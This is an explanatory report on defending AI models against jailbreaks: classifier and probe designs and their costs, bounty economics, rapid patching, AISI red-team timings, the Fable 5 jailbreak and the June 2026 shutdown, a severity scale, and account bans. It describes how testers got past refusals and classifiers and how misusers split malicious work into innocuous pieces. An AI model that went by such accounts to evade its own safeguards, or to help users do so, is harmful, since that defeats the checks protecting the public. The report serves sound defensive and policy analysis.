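According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours, and the active participants in the private bounty about 16. Most participants therefore stopped well short of 33 hours. The private bounty is good evidence that the prototype could withstand a couple of days' work from a skilled person, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand a couple of weeks' work.

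The public challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so no patch blocked a method that participants were still developing.

The safeguards report also says that the classifiers Anthropic prepared for release in May 2025 blocked 99.7% of 10,000 test cases made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They stopped 98.3% of effective attacks collected from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood that bounty. Both tests again used fixed lists of attacks. Anthropic warns that the released classifiers might be easier to beat than the ones people had attacked, because they were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests.

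### What a successful jailbreak is worth

An attacker who gets past the classifiers does not always get good answers. Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had a science background but no biology experience. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group of eight used only the internet, another used a model without safeguards, and the third used a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The third group's plans were no better than the internet group's, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better.

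With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautions against applying the result to other jailbreaks. Two later jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. But developers can't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak with which the model, with blocking turned off, solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

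### The 2026 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced some of the first system's weaknesses to judging answers without seeing the requests. An answer that looks harmless by itself can look plainly dangerous next to the request. They replaced the request classifier with one that reads both together and keeps checking as the model writes. Serious attacks became about half as frequent, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair of classifiers.

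To reduce the cost, they put a much cheaper check in front of it. While a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A "probe" uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the exchange is harmful:

chance of harm = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The system averages the score over recent text so that one odd word does not trigger it. For an open model of moderate size, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or word fragment. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

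The probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to the stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores before applying σ, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high. A false alarm from the probe usually takes only a little computing to handle, so the developers can make the probe very sensitive. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one will often fail against the other.

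The table compares four designs. A "serious attack" answers at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A "complete attack" answers all eight to that standard.

| Design | Relative cost of safeguards | Serious attacks found | Complete attacks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
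| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and the one serious attack took 30 hours to find. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The tests also used different Claude models, and one test used different questions and rewards.

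Whether any attack was complete also depends partly on the definition. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is three quarters, and the one serious attack on the final design succeeded on six of eight questions. It might count as universal by that standard, although eight questions are too few to represent a whole domain.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about a third. Both rates are low for an average user, though a biologist is likely to get more refusals because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

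OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model trained to apply OpenAI's policy decides what to block. On deliberately difficult test cases, the system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic has also extended its classifiers to cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5 and drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

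### Patching a known jailbreak

Classifiers make jailbreaks harder to find, and patching limits how long a jailbreak works once people share it. In rapid patching, a developer detects a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variations on it, and retrains the classifier on them. The developer uses variations because people who copy a jailbreak often change it. Peng and colleagues described the method in *Rapid Response* (2024), where they aimed to stop new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples of each.

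In the safeguards report, Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on the classifiers. It split them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, because a developer can only learn from attacks that have already happened. But both halves came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than an outsider's new attack would.

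Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deploying it could add days. Anthropic expected most repairs to take one to ten days in total, but expected a repair to take weeks or months if an attack exposed a basic flaw in the design. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a repair within one month was soon enough. The quick repairs are well within that limit, but the slower ones might not be.

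To find jailbreaks it needs to patch, Anthropic pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets, and it runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for successful attacks.

Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The hypothetical project described earlier takes 20 days if the user can get answers every day. It takes 100 days if a jailbreak works one day in five, and 200 if one works one day in ten. Each new jailbreak also has to reach the user before it stops working, much as a warning about a drink-driving checkpoint has to reach drivers before the checkpoint moves.

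That figure was a forecast, and it covers only jailbreaks that an ordinary internet search would find. Someone with a private jailbreak could keep using it for much longer. Patching also does little to prevent a harm that needs only a few answers, because a jailbreak that works for one day may be enough to get them.

Each patch can also increase false positives. In Anthropic's test, the retrained classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this. If they don't, a long series of patches could make a model steadily less useful to scientists while the average refusal rate hardly changes.

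### Paying for a discovery before anyone posts it

A bounty pays whoever finds a jailbreak to tell the developer first, so that the developer can fix the flaw before the jailbreak spreads. By May 2025 Anthropic was offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for methods that worked on more questions and produced better answers. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find one, the top reward works out to $520 an hour and the lowest to only $30.

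Most participants earn nothing. The public challenge paid $55,000, all of it to four entrants. The 339 more successful participants worked 3,700 hours in total, so the developer paid about $15 per hour of their work. This is cheap for the developer, but it leaves hundreds of people with partial results they cannot sell. Some may post these results, and someone else may be able to complete them.

The developer also has to outbid other buyers. Kriminal, the criminal chatbot service, charges at least $12.99 a month. At that price, a seller would need about 2,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $26,000. Selling the text of a jailbreak is also risky, because any customer could report it to Anthropic and claim the reward. The risk is smaller for a service like Kriminal, which doesn't have to show its customers the jailbreak.

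Anthropic considered an exclusive black-market sale unlikely because the seller would have to find the jailbreak well before anyone else and sell only to buyers who kept quiet. It acknowledged that the bounty would become less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty paid. It planned to watch for signs of this and raise the rewards if necessary.

A finder who wants an audience, as some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed did, may publish a jailbreak even when a private payment is available. A public challenge with named winners may appeal more to such people, and Anthropic's challenge drew entrants for two days before it offered any money. A finder might also publish because the reward seems too low for the work or because the developer rejects the report.

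The bounty's narrow scope has mixed effects. Someone who gets Claude to write sexual stories can't claim the bounty, so they have no financial reason to keep the method private. But Anthropic argues that narrow classifiers give people less reason to look for a universal jailbreak, because the classifiers interfere with few ordinary uses. That is plausible for people who just want an answer, but less so for those who enjoy the challenge.

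### How long experts need

AISI's tests give a rough measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find. In its trends report, the time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two tests. An expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The increase therefore reflects both the loss of a shared method and the greater difficulty of breaking the new safeguards.

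The figures for 2026 do not show another jump. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same time for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

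In July 2026 OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one before release, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

These times are not directly comparable because the seven-hour figure concerns biology, which developers often protect more heavily than other subjects, while the 2026 figures concern cybersecurity. AISI's testers also had help that outsiders lack. For GPT-5.6, they could read OpenAI's exact policy and the reasoning of the model that checked for misuse, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier biology tests, OpenAI turned off some protections so that AISI could examine the others separately. An outsider would probably need much longer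 than six hours, and a beginner would need even longer.

Inside access and expert attention may also help explain why AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 within hours, while FAR.AI, using automated prompts, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family.

Protection varies greatly between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker describing the testers' work says some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Jailbreaks outside the best-protected subjects could take only ten minutes. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that differences in resistance came mostly from how much work the developer had put into its defences.

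The results for OpenAI's next flagship were better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing companies, even with some inside access, found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Cybersecurity jailbreaks reported for earlier models no longer produced a working attack in OpenAI's tests, which suggests that the patches had lasted. OpenAI still found new jailbreaks in its own search, and then patched them.

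In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Automated search and collective effort

Hours of human work are becoming a poor measure of an attacker's effort because one expert can set a program to try thousands of prompts, as AISI's testers did in a case described by The Star. Cunningham and colleagues note that bounty participants found no complete attack on their design combining a small classifier with a larger one, but that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and considerable effort. The final design's 1,736 hours without a complete attack are therefore limited evidence of how well it would resist automated attacks.

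Developers can search automatically too, and they can afford to search much more. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded 10% of the time in the first round of tests and never after further repairs. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the search would have cost $1.4 million, which few amateurs could match and which is a hundred times FAR.AI's $14,000 threshold for the strongest models. But the developer has to find every important weakness, because an attacker needs only one, and the developer's search may miss an idea that a person would think of.

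The tests are also weak evidence about large groups that work together for months. If 1% of the 229,000 members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak had each spent an hour a week on Anthropic's challenge, they would have matched the 3,700 hours its participants spent in less than two weeks. Most of them would have been less skilled than the 339 participants. But forum members can build on one another's partial successes, which people competing for a prize have reason to hide. They can also continue for as long as the model is available, whereas the public challenge ended two days after the first entrants succeeded.

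A long public effort would also give the developer more chances to see and patch the method, so the outcome depends on whether new jailbreaks appear faster than old ones stop working. Developers could publish the dates when they learned of and fixed each universal jailbreak, without revealing its text. Those dates would show which is happening faster and let outsiders check Anthropic's forecast of one day in every five to ten, at least for the jailbreaks the company knows about.

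## The Fable 5 jailbreak and shutdown of June 2026

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 that led the US government to restrict the model three days after its release. Anthropic then shut off access for everyone for almost three weeks. Outsiders rarely learn who found a jailbreak, when the developer heard about it and what happened next, but they know more than usual about this one because of the government's restriction.

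### A release with a wide safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic considered the underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, therefore answers requests to Fable 5 on certain topics.

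ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reports that participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside testing organisations found none either. Anthropic still thought somebody would eventually find one. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it planned to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and store customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate any that got through.

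Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch. Suppose, hypothetically, that users send 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 would help an attacker. A classifier that blocks only requests that look clearly dangerous might stop 90 of those 100, along with 500 harmless requests. A classifier with a wide safety margin might stop 99, along with 8,000 harmless requests. The wide margin would then stop nine more harmful requests but also block 7,500 more harmless ones.

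The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but on launch day some security professionals joked about the refusals.

The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. A user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches material that is probably harmless anyway. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they go:

- A minor jailbreak gets answers from within the safety margin, or occasionally ones that are ambiguous.
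- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help.
- A universal jailbreak gets a wide range of harmful help.

A jailbreak counts as minor or harmful depending on where the developer thinks harm begins, and this became the main dispute over Fable 5.

### Pliny's public claim

The day after the release, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not treat their release as a security risk.

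Anthropic denied that Pliny had broken the safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. According to Anthropic, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had defeated them.

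The point about the wrong model is plausible, because a user whose request went to Opus 4.8 could easily think the answer came from Fable 5. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can test little from screenshots. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, disagreed, writing that people had got round the restriction within days. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. Refusal training is a safeguard, so getting round it with prompts is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answers would not help anyone build a weapon.

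### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Pliny's claim does not seem to have prompted the government's order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. That description fits Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and whose researchers were testing Fable 5 that week.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read the researchers' report, gives the best outside description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got useful output another way and turned it by hand into scripts for testing repairs. According to Anthropic, the model also wrote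 code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

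Accounts of 12 June differ. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks's version, in which the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow.

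The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use export controls on AI models and on access to them. American rules treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

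The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm. A company that could verify nationality would have had to cut off far fewer people. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported from the letter that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls.

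### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could also produce the report's single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique was a minor jailbreak that had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

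That argument is weakest when applied to the exploit. In a later description of the safeguards, Anthropic lists repairing known flaws as harmless but developing exploits as one of the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that list, the demonstration went beyond the safety margin. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 is a good reason to think the demonstration did little harm, but it doesn't show that the classifiers worked as intended.

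Anthropic also chose the models and ran the comparison itself. Moussouris independently described the technique as ordinary defensive work, though she did so at Anthropic's invitation. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, which offers some further support, but its automated tests did not check Amazon's report.

Even if the comparison is right, it covers only what this technique obtained. Somebody might still find a way to reach the model's stronger abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model posed the same risk, because none matched Mythos. Anthropic and the government could both be right about the facts, because Anthropic was describing the jailbreak and the official was describing the underlying model.

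### The new classifier and its cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Suppose that an attempt gets through 1% of the time and that each attempt is independent. An attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries:

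1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

Anthropic's monitoring would give it many chances to detect those attempts, and a successful one might yield very little. But the 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic has not said how the new classifier performs against variations, and in 2023 variations got past OpenAI's repair.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon. The repair may therefore do little to stop an attacker from finding those flaws, although it does close one route to the stronger model.

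Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful for defence. The first claim was too strong if the 99% figure is accurate, but the second seems to have been right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the safeguards still flagged defensive work and sent it to weaker models.

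A developer can later narrow a safety margin that proves too wide. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier trigger on far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### The government's reasons and its critics

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

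In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler placed the job of assessing models with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported that opinion accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown, unless officials thought even a small remaining risk was too high for such a capable model.

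There were also reasons for distrust unrelated to Amazon. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which organisations could use an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models. The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

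A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and accused the company of overconfidence. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic produced a classifier within three weeks after first arguing that the finding did not matter. But the government's standard was unclear. Willison (2026) quotes a report in which one option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, and another was a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Anthropic thinks the first is impossible at present, and a company cannot test whether it has met the second.

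Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do similar work and that the order took a good tool away from defenders. The letter is strong evidence that people in the field valued Fable 5, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed no other outside expert had read Amazon's report. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order had a very weak legal basis, because Congress had not written the export laws for AI systems used over the internet.

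The government's treatment of OpenAI a few weeks later looks more lenient. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release in July after Washington lifted a restriction on access, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks. The newsletter calls this the same pattern that took Fable 5 offline, but a universal jailbreak is more serious than the narrow one Amazon reported. OpenAI's repairs before the release may explain some of the difference in treatment.

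Most enforcement against jailbreaks falls on users, but the order penalized the developer and customers who had done nothing wrong. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. The threat of such orders could deter careless releases, but it could also encourage concealment, as Malik and Sanchirico found for heavier fines. A company that may lose its best product over a minor jailbreak has less reason to tell officials about one or to let business partners look for one. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly warned that AI companies might become less open with the government.

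### A scale for jailbreak severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
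- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (none) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Assessors can raise that level, for instance if a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

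Sharing a jailbreak directly affects its rating. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak and reports it confidentially to the developer, then someone later posts it on a public forum. Nothing else about the jailbreak changes. The scores below are invented and assume that each axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Axis | Known only to the tester and developer | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
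| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

The extra four points could raise the jailbreak's severity by a level, so a developer that prioritizes fixes by severity would have to fix it sooner. If the capability gain had been zero, publication would have made no difference.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points works somewhat like multiplying risks. One way to read the scale is

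risk ≈ gain × breadth × ease × availability

Sharing a jailbreak with more people multiplies the harm it can do, but a jailbreak that can do no harm stays harmless however widely people share it. The zero rule therefore makes sense, although Anthropic does not present the scale as an exact formula.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its hypothetical example, somebody jailbreaks an AI model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool can. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is serious. The same jailbreak today would provide no gain, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. So although publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe, its severity can eventually fall to zero once the flaw it finds is published.

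By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably get level 0. The rating depends heavily on that one comparison, because a developer that can show a jailbreak adds nothing does not have to consider how many people have it or how easy it is to use. The rating also depends on other companies' safeguards. If every leading model gave the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of any one of them would appear to add nothing, even though the developers together could have prevented the harm.

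Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. A company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to rate them as minor. They want published criteria and appeals to an independent expert, and eventually an outside organisation that grades reports and passes them to every affected company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has both experience of the subject and a professional interest in it.

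### Reporting a jailbreak or holding it back

After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's paid bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks is much stricter. Participants may not disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference more to outside pressure after the Fable 5 order than to the severity of the risks.

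Other companies offer less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

On 24 July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and to be withholding it. Ten days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave named GPT-5.6 Sol as the most recent advanced model with a known universal jailbreak. They described the Fable 5 case only as an alleged narrow jailbreak. Pliny's claim therefore remains unconfirmed.

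## Account bans, vetted access and delayed release

Besides using classifiers to screen requests, developers can close the accounts of people who misuse a model, offer some abilities only to customers they have checked, or delay a model's public release until its safeguards improve. A shared jailbreak is less useful against these measures because copying a prompt doesn't give anyone a trusted account or access to a restricted model.

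### Finding misuse across many conversations

Harmful work may look innocent in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play because it showed neither the payments nor the deception. In another case, an Iranian user developed malicious software through free accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests but did worse when the user broke the work into pieces that resembled ordinary web development.

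Developers therefore also look at accounts over time, much as average-speed cameras measure a driver's speed over a whole stretch of road. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. Then they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Some leads come from other companies. Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. A lead from WhatsApp began the investigation of a Cambodia-based group described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

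Some users also reveal what they are trying to hide. People working for three Iranian propaganda bodies used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country, to hide their location, but then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions.

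To link accounts, investigators can combine clues that prove little alone. Suppose that two accounts picked at random have a one in a million chance of belonging to the same operator. They share a VPN exit point, which is 1,000 times more common among accounts with the same operator, and an unusual prompt template, which is 10,000 times more common. The odds that one operator runs both are then

(1 / 1,000,000) × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 to 1

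or about 91%. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake news through 29 Claude accounts left a clue of this kind by always ordering 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time.

The calculation works only if the clues are independent, and resellers can make them misleading. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. These customers would all have shared its network address, and perhaps its software, so investigators could easily blame one customer for another's actions.

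### How long misuse lasted

The table gives the periods Anthropic reports for some of its cases. Distillation here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission.

| Case | Reported period | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves using a victim's stolen key | About three weeks | Attacks on several other organisations |
| French-speaking political hacker using stolen keys | One month | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
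| Researcher planning bird flu experiments | Several weeks | Thousands of messages |
| Reseller's relay account | Days | Tens of thousands of messages |
| Distillation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million exchanges |

These figures show how long the activity lasted, not how quickly Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not give a typical delay.

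A ban can still interrupt a long project. Anthropic closed a French advertising agency's account before the agency's network of about 70 fake news sites had attracted much of an audience, although the network had already published at least 8,913 articles. Bans are much less useful against quick attacks. One of the data thieves used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban on the same day might have come too late for that company, though it could have protected the next target.

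A ban also cannot undo finished work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic could stop the consultant's design work but not the surveillance.

### What a banned user loses

A ban deters people only if they value the account. Suppose misuse is worth $50 to someone and a new account costs $20. Even if the developer bans them every time, they gain $30. For someone who would lose $1,000 with a paid account full of saved work, the same misuse becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 5%. More certain detection usually deters crime best, but it does little to deter misuse when accounts are easy to replace.

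Some offenders easily replace banned accounts. The people whom Anthropic links to Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. At a hypothetical $5 each, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $25,000, which is trivial for a large company. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, but the operator was back within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia.

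Anthropic traces suspicious accounts to an organisation, bans them together, and watches for the same behaviour in new accounts. This can increase the penalty as well as the chance of detection. A Russian team that used Claude to build software for attack drones had nine accounts, eight of which it used only for ordinary freelance work. Losing all nine would hurt the team much more than losing the one it used for weapons.

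Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. These bans are evidence of enforcement, but not of a fall in misuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published measurements of how much bans deter misuse. They could start by publishing the share of banned users who return and how long their new accounts last. The cases in their reports mostly involve governments, companies and organised criminals, so they provide little evidence about whether an amateur who copies a jailbreak from a forum would stop after a warning.

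### Vetted access

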